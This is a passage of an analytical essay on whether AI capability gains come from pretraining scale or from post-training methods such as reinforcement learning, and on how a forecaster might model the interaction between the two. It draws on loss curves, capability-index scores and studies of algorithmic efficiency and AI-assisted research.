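Anthropic's loss curve provides a partial check on OpenAI's results. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) in reply to Pachocki. The two companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). Anthropic's curve also falls over time, and an unreleased model from November 2026 brought a large further drop, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This makes it harder to dismiss recent pretraining progress as a peculiarity of OpenAI's test.

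### Eighteen months on one base model

During the pause, OpenAI's models improved greatly. Kourabi and Patel report that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, and that for 18 months all of the gains came from post-training and more RL compute. By the end of that period, graders rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a human expert's in about 71% of comparisons on GDPval, a set of professional tasks that typically take an expert several hours.

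Kaplan's figures allow a more precise comparison. They use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while log-perplexity barely changed. GPT-4.5's better pretraining added only 10 points. Kaplan uses this to argue against limiting AI development by pretraining loss alone, since GPT-4.5 would reach such a limit before the more capable o3.

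Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its two successors, known as 3.6 and 3.7, have almost the same pretraining loss, according to IT之家, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. This is consistent with Amodei's remark that most of the improvement in 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training.

These figures are strong evidence that new methods can produce large gains without a better base model, but they don't show that the gains would have been equally large on a weaker or stronger one. Testing whether the gain depends on the base model takes four scores, and the table above has three: a weaker base without reasoning training (GPT-4o), the same base with it (o3), and a stronger base without it (GPT-4.5). The missing score is for GPT-4.5 with o3's training. That model would score about 159 if the gain doesn't depend on the base model, and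 higher if the training helps a stronger base more.

OpenAI never released such a model. GPT-5.5's base has a log-perplexity similar to GPT-4.5's, but GPT-5.5 came out in 2026 with newer post-training, so we can't use its score as a substitute.

Equal log-perplexity also doesn't guarantee that the base models were identical. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI collects data from its post-training programs and feeds it back into mid-training. Adding worked mathematics to mid-training, for example, might barely improve predictions of OpenAI's code but make later RL much more effective. The two versions of Llama in the *OctoThinker* experiment scored almost the same before RL and very differently after it. A proponent of the methods-only view could fairly count this kind of mid-training as a method, but if OpenAI's base models differed in this way, RL alone did not produce the 22 points.

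### Could the same methods have worked on GPT-3.5?

The other reading of the pause is that GPT-4 was already capable enough for reasoning training to work. This fits Pachocki's account of how GPT-4's skill with a chain of thought led to reasoning models. If this reading is right, o1 and o3 benefited from pretraining that OpenAI had finished years earlier. Progress during the pause would then be compatible with the idea that scaling helps post-training, because the benefit of better pretraining arrived late.

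This is plausible, but the log-perplexity series can't confirm it. We would need to know how well o1's training would have worked on GPT-3.5's base model, which has a log-perplexity of 0.99. If it had worked nearly as well, OpenAI could have built reasoning models without GPT-4, but if it had failed, something that changed between 0.99 and 0.91 mattered. The earlier evidence suggests the answer would depend on the task, since RL can improve even very weak base models on grade-school problems.

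The index rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 but by only 6.5 from o1 to o3, even though Ord estimates that o3 used about ten times as much RL compute. The smaller second gain doesn't show that OpenAI was using up its base model's untapped ability. The first step introduced long reasoning and the second extended it, so we would expect a smaller gain even if the base model had plenty of ability left to draw on.

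Over a longer period, there is little sign of a slowdown. In a later entry on the running page *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that the best models' scores on the public version of the index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024 and continued at that pace. The speed-up initially came from OpenAI alone. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that they were benefiting from large-scale reasoning RL, as OpenAI's had earlier.

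OpenAI's faster progress began while log-perplexity was flat, so better pretraining can't have been the immediate cause. This is some of the best evidence for the methods-only view. The timing at Anthropic is harder to interpret, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already a reasoning model in early 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, a working method was not enough, and Anthropic may have needed more RL compute, better practice problems or a better base model to get the full benefit.

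Other companies took a different approach. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google spent less than 5% as much compute on post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as on pretraining it, and that Google, Anthropic and xAI all gained significantly from scaling up pretraining. So companies could, at least to some extent, choose between better pretraining and more RL. Google's stronger base models may still have gained more from each unit of RL, but we can't tell from these figures whether they did.

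### How much of the gain came from longer thinking?

A reasoning model usually writes far more than its predecessor before it answers, and the extra text costs money with every use. In October 2025, Ord tried to separate the benefit of this extra text from the direct effect of RL. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the version known as 3.6, which he assumed was its starting point.

Ord plotted 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale. The points formed a roughly straight line, and 3.6 lay slightly below it. The vertical distance between 3.6 and the line is the gain from RL when both models write the same amount. The rest of the gain comes from 3.7 writing longer answers.

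| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5, the hardest competition problems in the set | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, a practice mathematics competition | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens. The exact shares are uncertain, particularly for the mock competition, because a straight line can't continue past 100%. Ord found that RL still had the smaller share with S-shaped curves.

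Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI earlier suggested a roughly even split. They measured the direct effect of RL by switching off 3.7's thinking mode. But even with thinking off, it wrote about twice as much as 3.6, so their figure for RL included some of the benefit of longer answers.

Ord's split is more useful for estimating costs than for explaining what caused the gains. The comparison doesn't include a score for 3.6 writing 30 times as much. If the older model would have repeated itself, then the 28-point gain on MATH required both RL and longer answers. Ord acknowledges that RL taught the model to use the extra tokens productively. A company that skipped the RL and paid for longer answers would probably have gotten much less than 82% of the gain.

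The analysis also covers only one base model, so it can't show whether longer thinking helps stronger models more. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki suggests that better pretraining can replace some of this thinking, because it lets models do more reasoning without writing it out. If so, a stronger base model might gain fewer points from a long chain of thought on a given problem, but become able to use one on harder problems.

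Some readers accepted Ord's division but rejected his view that pretraining scaling had stalled. They pointed out that GPT-4.5 used only about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, while GPT-4 had used about a hundred times as much as GPT-3. They thought GPT-4.5 disappointed because the step was too small, and that larger data centers would bring further gains. The fall in log-perplexity in 2026 supports their expectation that pretraining would recover, but it doesn't show that compute was the reason. Ord replied that the scaling laws might still hold, and that his concern was the practical benefit companies were getting from them.

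### Why the gains from RL were cheap

Ord also estimated how much RL compute the gains had taken. In OpenAI's charts for o1, letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Later results for o1 and o3 fit the same trend, with 10,000 times more RL compute raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

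Companies could afford these increases only because they started out spending so little on RL. By Ord's rough estimate, RL compute had grown about a millionfold by October 2025, while the total cost of training a model had at most doubled. Once a company spends as much on RL as on pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point.

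During the pause, OpenAI kept its base model but multiplied its RL compute several times over at little extra cost, so the pause does not show what new ideas could achieve with a fixed budget. RL compute counts as a source of progress under the methods-only view, but a forecaster can't assume that it will grow as cheaply during the next pause.

### Measuring reasoning in units of pretraining

How much additional pretraining would have matched the gains from reasoning training? The published figures allow some rough calculations.

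GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4 and scored 10 index points more than GPT-4o. If GPT-4o used about as much compute as GPT-4, then ten times as much pretraining added 10 points, and o1's gain of 15.5 points was equivalent to about 35 times as much pretraining.

Ord uses estimates that 1,000 times more thinking is worth about as much as 100 times more training compute. At that rate, making Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers 30 times longer was worth about as much as ten times more training compute. At Jones's rate for the game Hex, it was worth about 17 times more.

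The last yardstick is the slope that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated in their study of 179 models. On their scale, GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5.

| Improvement | Equivalent increase in training compute | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 to 3.7, whole gain | × 5 | GPT-4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 to 3.7, longer answers only | × 10 | Ord's exchange rate |
| GPT-4o to o1 | × 35 | GPT-4.5 |
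| GPT-4o to o3 | × 160 | GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | × 28 | Slope from 179 models |

The estimates for Claude show how imprecise this is, since they imply that longer answers alone are worth more than the whole gain, which is impossible. The last estimate varies from 16 to more than 100, depending on which slope is used from the range that Ho and colleagues found.

The figures for o1 and o3 also depend heavily on GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 was an unusually poor use of compute, it inflates the compute-equivalent gains from the reasoning methods. For example, if ten times more pretraining normally adds 15 index points instead of 10, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 would be equivalent to 29 times more compute instead of 160.

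Even the lower estimates are large, given that the first round of reasoning training added only about 1% to the cost of training a model. But, as before, gains measured on one base model can't show whether scaling makes post-training improvements more likely to work.

### The jump in 2026

OpenAI's models gained major new abilities after its pretraining improved again. Pachocki says the company had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began once it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He also associates log-perplexities below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity.

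The mathematics results are better evidence than most before-and-after comparisons because OpenAI kept giving its models the same kind of problem. While those models used GPT-4o's base, large increases in RL did not produce comparable results. The breakthroughs came within months of a much better base model, which suggests that pretraining was at least part of the cause.

However, RL also improved in 2026. OpenAI trained its newer models more on long tasks, and the model at 0.76 differed from its predecessors in post-training as well as pretraining. Mathematics and cybersecurity are also among the best subjects for RL, because a program can check a formal proof or confirm that an attack worked. We can't tell from the timing alone how much pretraining and post-training each contributed.

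The suddenness of the jump doesn't settle this either. As with the long agent tasks discussed earlier, a small rise in reliability per step could make rare successes on long proofs frequent, and either better pretraining or better RL could produce that rise.

No one predicted that research mathematics would arrive at a log-perplexity of 0.76, either. Pachocki accepts that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level, so he could match abilities to levels only afterwards. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Naming some of them before OpenAI reached that level would better test how well log-perplexity predicts what a model can do after post-training.

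Even if the better base model caused the whole jump, some or all of it could have come directly from pretraining, since GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o without any reasoning training. To find out whether the same post-training helps a better base model more, OpenAI would have to run its 2026 post-training on GPT-4o's base as well and test both models on the same open problems before and after post-training.

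People also disagree about why log-perplexity fell so fast. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that the simplest explanation is a backlog of research. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once, starting with a model code-named Spud around March 2026. It then had enough unused compute for several larger training runs in quick succession. The gap of five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra fits this explanation, because outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. gw criticizes METR for leaving this explanation out of its report.

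Kourabi and Patel had already written in January 2026 that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems and would progress even faster. Pachocki likewise attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

If the backlog explanation is right, OpenAI's log-perplexity should soon fall more slowly, even if RL continues to expand. Comparing the model's gains from new post-training methods before and after such a slowdown would be a better test than the jump itself, because releasing a backlog can bring improvements in data, training methods and compute at once.

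### What made Claude Mythos Preview so capable?

The same disagreement arose over Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 but did not release generally because of its hacking ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that the model scored about 161 on the company's capability index, compared with 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Anthropic's models had been improving by about 16 points a year, so the 8-point gain was roughly six months of progress in two. Anthropic estimates a speed-up of 1.9 to 4.3 times, depending on where it assumes the new trend begins.

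Anthropic credits human research but won't reveal the details. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks larger or better pretraining was probably a substantial part of the cause, and guesses that training took around 10²⁷ operations. According to leaked information, the model belongs to a new tier, larger than Opus.

Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, also thinks that Mythos was probably much larger than earlier models, but he attributes most of its hacking ability to RL. In his view, pretraining brings broad but modest improvements, while a large jump in one skill usually means that a company trained for it directly. Mythos improved most at cyberattacks, substantially at software engineering and less in most other areas. Millidge suspects that Anthropic had added many cybersecurity environments to its RL for the first time.

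Cyberattacks are well suited to this kind of training. There is plenty of open-source software to attack, and checking whether an attack succeeded is much easier than carrying one out. Anthropic's models could already write and run code, so they would have succeeded often enough for RL to begin. Millidge thinks that base models generally have a lot of unused capacity, and that the main obstacles are building the environments and collecting enough example solutions to get RL started.

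The two explanations may apply to different parts of the improvement. Cybersecurity environments could account for an exceptional gain in hacking, but an 8-point rise on an index that combines many benchmarks suggests a broader cause. Anthropic calculated the index partly from internal benchmarks, so the broader gain may look larger than it would on public tests.

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.7's index score fell on the older, slower trend. If new post-training methods were the main reason for Mythos's overall improvement, we might expect Opus 4.7 to have benefited from them too, unless Anthropic didn't have time to use them on both models or chose not to. If Anthropic did use them on both, either better pretraining raised Mythos's score directly, or the same methods worked better on its stronger base model. The second possibility would be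 a tailwind, but we can't distinguish it from a direct benefit of pretraining without scores for both models before post-training.

Later Claude models make it less likely that Mythos was just a one-time improvement. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart of Anthropic's index scores and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data well. The chart also includes some unreleased models that dprkay takes to be built on the same pretrained models as Anthropic's public releases. The models in each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, compared with 8 points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos. But they may have had very similar post-training, so the small differences don't show that post-training contributes little.

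A statement from Anthropic casts doubt on Greenblatt's estimate of the compute. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than a tenth of Greenblatt's guess. Mythos Preview may have been an exception, especially since Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations. If it was not, better data or more efficient pretraining must have produced much of the improvement that Greenblatt attributed to scale.

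Millidge's explanation led him to predict that open-source developers could probably match Mythos's hacking ability within about a year by applying similar RL to existing base models. If they succeed by the spring of 2027 with base models that predate Mythos, and without distillation from Mythos or another model of its class, a much larger base model can't have been essential.

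## Whether scale also speeds up the discovery of new methods

Most of the evidence so far concerns whether a known method works better on a stronger base model. Scaling could also change how many good methods researchers find, which the four-score test can't measure. If a company finds two useful post-training methods a year but would find four with ten times the compute, scaling would double the rate of post-training progress, even if each method improved every base model by the same amount.

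Scale could speed up the discovery of new methods because more compute allows more and larger experiments, or because stronger models do some of the research. The most detailed measurements of how progress in methods depends on scale come from pretraining.

### One discovery at two levels of compute

An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations were responsible. They took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, and undid one improvement at a time. The table shows how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same log-perplexity:

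| Improvement undone | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|
| Rescaling a layer's inputs instead of its outputs | × 1.87 |
| A better rule for adjusting the parameters (AdamW) | × 1.67 |
| A better way to represent word order | × 1.44 |
| A better activation function, part of each layer's calculation | × 1.17 |
| A better schedule for the size of the adjustments | less than × 1.05 |

These gains are small, and they overlap. The separate gains from every improvement except AdamW multiply to 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues removed those improvements together, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute. This combined gain did not grow noticeably with scale.

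The change to Transformers was different. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers, and fitted this curve to the results:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

L is log-perplexity and C is training compute. A is a constant for each type of network, and 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model could avoid on the test text. The exponent α was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Ten times more compute therefore removes about 19% of a Transformer's avoidable error but only 14% of an LSTM's, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale:

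| | To reach a log-perplexity of 5.3 | To reach 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | about 10¹⁵ operations | about 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| LSTM | about 8 × 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer's advantage | × 7.9 | × 29 |

(These log-perplexities are far higher than OpenAI's because the models are tiny and the test text is different.)

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for training a notable model in 2023. They estimate that, at that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers increased compute efficiency by a factor of 352, and that changing how developers divided compute between model size and training text contributed a further factor of 3.7. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, so that 100 times more compute meant about 29 times more parameters but only 3.5 times more text. DeepMind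 researchers later found that developers should increase both in equal proportion.

Multiplying by the factor of 2.6 from improvements that help equally at every scale brings the total to about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 3.1 of the total's 3.5 orders of magnitude, or 88%.

The 2023 figures are very uncertain because the largest experiments used almost 100,000 times less compute than those figures assume. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, while keeping the measured performance at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, gives a total of anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. But the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every version of the calculation.

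### Efficiency can rise without new discoveries

The 88% is mostly evidence that existing discoveries became more valuable as developers scaled up, not that developers made discoveries more often. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the difference with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They assume that this design is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every scale. If a company trains a larger model of this kind each year, its measured efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of the Transformer. The company has found no new methods, so a forecaster who saw only the 63% would overestimate how fast it was finding better ones.

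Their results do suggest one way a lack of compute could slow discovery. Small experiments can understate how useful a method would be at larger scales. Suppose that method A makes training 1.5 times more efficient at every scale. Method B makes it only 1.1 times more efficient at 10²¹ operations, but that multiplier doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. A company that can only run tests at 10²¹ operations will choose A and perhaps abandon B, even though B would make training 8.8 times more efficient at 10²⁴. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might even lower performance in small tests but raise it in large ones.

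### How far this carries over to post-training

Gundlach and colleagues studied pretraining algorithms but not reinforcement learning (RL) or scaffolds, which they think may also depend on scale. We can't apply the 88% to post-training because their measure, log-perplexity, misses most of what post-training adds, and because post-training methods vary much more in how their gains change with scale. In the chess experiment, the return to additional RL grew modestly with pretraining, while the gain from some scaffolds shrank as models improved.

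Small experiments probably do hide some methods that would work at larger scale. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the scores of Google's smallest LaMDA models and more than doubled those of the largest. A researcher with only the small models would have had good reason to give up on the method. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, RL with longer answers also looked worse at first, and they would have rejected it if they had stopped the runs early.

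But revealing a hidden post-training method is usually cheaper than revealing a hidden pretraining method. To test a pretraining method at large scale, a company has to train a large model from scratch, while a post-training researcher can start from the strongest existing base model. So if pretraining halted, researchers could still test post-training methods at the scale already reached. No one has published an equivalent of Gundlach's study for post-training, which would measure how much each method developed since 2022 adds to base models of several sizes.

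### Would researchers have found other methods?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If so, discovery may also depend less on scale than past progress implies. Suppose that half of all good ideas help most in very large training runs and half help most in small ones. A company that expects its compute to grow tenfold will pursue the ideas suited to large runs, because they will help more by the time it can use them. Ten years later, nearly all the methods in use will depend on scale, even though researchers could have found just as many that don't. Gundlach and colleagues can't rule this out, because they tested well-known methods that developers had already adopted while scaling up their models.

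There is some evidence that people find improvements at a fixed scale when they look for them. The same economics paper mentions that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's log-perplexity by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. However, some of those improvements may have come from research on much larger models, so we can't tell from this figure what people would have found with small models alone.

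The 18 months OpenAI spent on GPT-4o's base model are a closer parallel for post-training. The company turned to reasoning training, as we would expect if researchers pursue whatever kind of progress is possible. But RL compute was growing quickly, so OpenAI was still scaling, only at a different stage of training.

I expect the reply is at least partly right, since companies choose research projects with their future compute in mind. But it doesn't show how productive the other projects would have been. A good test would be to follow groups whose compute has stayed the same for years, such as some university laboratories, and measure how quickly their methods improve.

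### More compute for experiments

Scaling up also gives researchers more chances to find new methods. With 10²⁵ operations for experiments, a team can test 100 ideas at 10²³ operations each, or 1,000 ideas at 10²². The larger tests are better at revealing methods like B. With ten times the compute, the team could run all 1,000 tests at the larger size.

OpenAI's data fit this account, but they don't separate the effect of compute from other causes. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. In its September announcement, OpenAI said this coincided with more available compute and wider use of Codex, its coding agent. It also called compute a limit on progress that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

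The importance of this limit depends on whether research labor, from people or AI agents, can replace compute. Two simple formulas show how much is at stake:

progress = √(labor × compute)

progress = the smaller of labor and compute

Suppose labor and compute both start at 1, and AI agents then quadruple the labor while compute stays the same. Progress doubles under the first formula, because researchers can partly make up for the missing compute by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from each one. Progress doesn't change under the second formula, because researchers can't test more ideas without more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats experimental compute as a possible bottleneck of this second kind.

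OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey that asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. So the typical respondent thought that agents could make up for a substantial loss of compute. If progress followed a version of the first formula with different weights for labor and compute, these answers would also mean that losing 1% of compute slows progress about 1.4 times as much as losing 1% of the staff. But the trade was hypothetical, and three months may be too short for a lack of large experiments to matter.

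OpenAI's activity figures give some support to the opposite view. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, observes that researchers' use of coding agents had grown about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off. A shortage of compute would explain this, but so would larger experiments or agents that spend most of their time on other work, and we can't tell which from the number of experiments alone.

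The effect of a pause in pretraining on the discovery of new methods would also depend on why companies paused. If they agreed to stop large pretraining runs but kept their chips, they would have more compute for post-training experiments. If they stopped because they had run out of money or chips, they would have to cut back on experiments too.

### Stronger models as researchers

A stronger model can lead to a new method just by showing researchers what is possible, as GPT-4's use of a chain of thought did for OpenAI. It can also suggest the idea, write the code or run the experiments.

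OpenAI asked its researchers where the core ideas behind two recent models came from, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they identified as central, although AI models helped to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another came up with the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

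For both models, the post-training and safety-monitoring researchers said that people came up with every idea they named. So there is some evidence that stronger models now contribute core ideas to pretraining, but none here that they do so for post-training. This evidence comes from a few researchers' recollections of two models, and it is often hard to tell who came up with an idea in a long conversation. One pretraining researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

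AI can speed up discovery even when people supply the ideas, because it helps them test more of them. TechRadar reports that coding agents have cut the time it takes to try out an experimental tool from several days to one. But agents are still poor at some of the work that matters most for post-training. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives their success rate as 79% for monitoring training runs but only 29% for building the environments in which developers train and evaluate models. OpenAI's researchers also think they are still better than the agents at choosing which ideas to pursue.

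### Has research actually become faster?

The strongest evidence that scale speeds up the discovery of new methods comes from Anthropic. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (1.9 times as fast on its capability index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

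The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. But Anthropic's compute could still have grown at the old rate, and the new methods might not have worked without that growth. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the following year, but it had little confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

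In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence. If they were even roughly right, something other than individual productivity must be limiting the company's overall progress, which only doubled. The limit could be compute or the judgment needed to choose and interpret experiments. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

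The speed-up at OpenAI looks smaller. According to the same Russian report, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. The two figures use different versions of the index and overlapping periods, so the 17% difference is only a rough guide. Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's results are a reason to doubt METR's explanation, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and its researchers use them heavily. If AI assistance had nearly doubled the pace at one company, we would expect a large effect at the other. Anthropic might have used its models more effectively, or other research advances might explain more of its progress than METR thinks.

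### Could better models replace growth in compute?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in training compute or human labor. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find further improvements. But those improvements also tend to become harder to find. In the paper's basic model, progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

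a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when algorithms become 1% more efficient, without help from AI. In most industries economists have studied, it is well below 1. With AI's help, a 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency also raises the model's capabilities by c%, and each 1% increase in capabilities raises the rate of new improvements by b%. For example, if a is 0.5, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5, then a + bc is 0.9. Better models then speed up research, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency gradually falls.

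The paper estimates that each one-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Since the launch of coding agents, the actual increase has been around 9% per point. Over eight points, 9% per point compounds to about twice the productivity, while 15% would give about three times. Both estimates are rough, and the actual figure has been rising, so the paper doesn't rule out the figure passing the threshold soon.

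The capabilities in this calculation can come from either pretraining or post-training. After a halt in pretraining, a company could still use RL to build better research agents, which could help it find new post-training methods. At 9% per point, we expect this would soften the slowdown but not prevent it. If the figure rises above 15%, and the company has enough compute for its experiments, discovery could keep accelerating on existing base models.

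## Putting the tailwind into a forecast

A forecaster can allow for a tailwind in four steps:

1. Choose a measure of capability and a date. An index that combines many benchmarks is safer than a single benchmark, which may reach its maximum before the date.
2. Forecast s, the progress that better pretraining would bring by then if post-training stayed as it is.
3. Forecast m, the progress that new methods would bring if developers had to keep using today's base models.
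4. Choose k, the strength of the interaction, then repeat the forecast with other values.

The simplest way to combine them is

progress = s + m + k × s × m

Methods contribute m × (1 + k × s) in total, so each unit of pretraining progress increases their gain by a fraction k of m. The effect of today's base models on new methods is already included in m, because developers would still have those models if pretraining stopped.

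Suppose, for illustration, that s and m are both 2. If k is 0.3, progress is 2 + 2 + 1.2, or 5.2. If k is 0, it is 4. When pretraining stops, s becomes zero and both forecasts fall to 2, a loss of 3.2 with k at 0.3 and 2 with k at 0.

| k | Pretraining continues (s = 2) | Half the pace (s = 1) | Pretraining stops (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
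| 0.3 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2 |

The interaction ranged from negative to strongly positive in the experiments described earlier, depending on the method and the measure, so a forecast that uses only one value of k is too confident.

The interaction also matters more in longer forecasts. If s and m each grow by 1 a year and k is 0.3, the interaction accounts for 13% of all progress after one year and 38% after four.

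### Two forecasters who agree about the past

Comparing 5.2 with 4 exaggerates one disagreement. As with Aschenbrenner's sum, two forecasters can agree on the total and disagree only about how much of it would remain after a halt.

Epoch AI's trend of 14 index points a year gives 28 points in two years. Suppose pretraining compute grows tenfold in that time and adds 10 points directly, as the comparison of GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o suggests. A forecaster who assumes no tailwind attributes the other 18 points to methods. A forecaster who sets k at 0.03 per index point (the same strength as 0.3 if one unit is worth 10 points) attributes about 14 to methods and 4 to the interaction. If pretraining compute stops growing, the first forecaster expects 18 points over two years and the second expects about 14.

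So a halt lowers the forecast by 10 points without a tailwind and 14 with one. Even a fairly strong tailwind matters less here than the direct loss of pretraining progress, and forecasts of pretraining differ widely. At the rate METR measured after February 2026, OpenAI's log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. At the earlier rate, it would take almost three years. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. Anyone who attributes the 2026 jump to a backlog of research, however, should expect a slowdown. A forecaster with limited time should probably spend more of it estimating s than k.

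### When methods may fail

So far m has been a fixed amount, but many research projects produce nothing useful. Suppose developers try ten methods, each with an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If a stronger base model raises each method's chance to 20%, the chance that at least one works rises to 89%.

| Chance for each method | Expected number that work | At least one works | At least three work |
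|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 65% | 7% |
| 20% | 2 | 89% | 32% |

The last column shows why the forecaster has to decide how many successes the prediction requires. Doubling each method's chance makes at least one success about 1.4 times as likely, but at least three successes more than four times as likely. A tailwind therefore matters most to forecasts of abilities that depend on several new methods.

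This version fits into the same equation. Doubling the chances doubles the expected value of m, so k × s equals 1. If the doubling took two units of pretraining progress, k is 0.5.

Real methods are not independent, because all ten would start from the same base model and would probably share practice problems, chips and researchers. Suppose the base model has a 50% chance of being good enough for this kind of method. If it is, each method has a 20% chance of working, and if it isn't, none of them works. Each method still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only 45%.

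If more pretraining then guaranteed a good enough base model, the chance would rise from 45% to 89%. A forecaster who assumed independence would have expected it to rise from 65%, and so would be too optimistic about a future without scaling and underestimate how much scaling could help.

When two methods prevent the same mistakes, their combined gain is smaller than the sum of their separate gains, so the expected number of successes can overstate progress. Some methods also depend on others. For example, long agent tasks require a model that has already learned to reason.

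### Common errors

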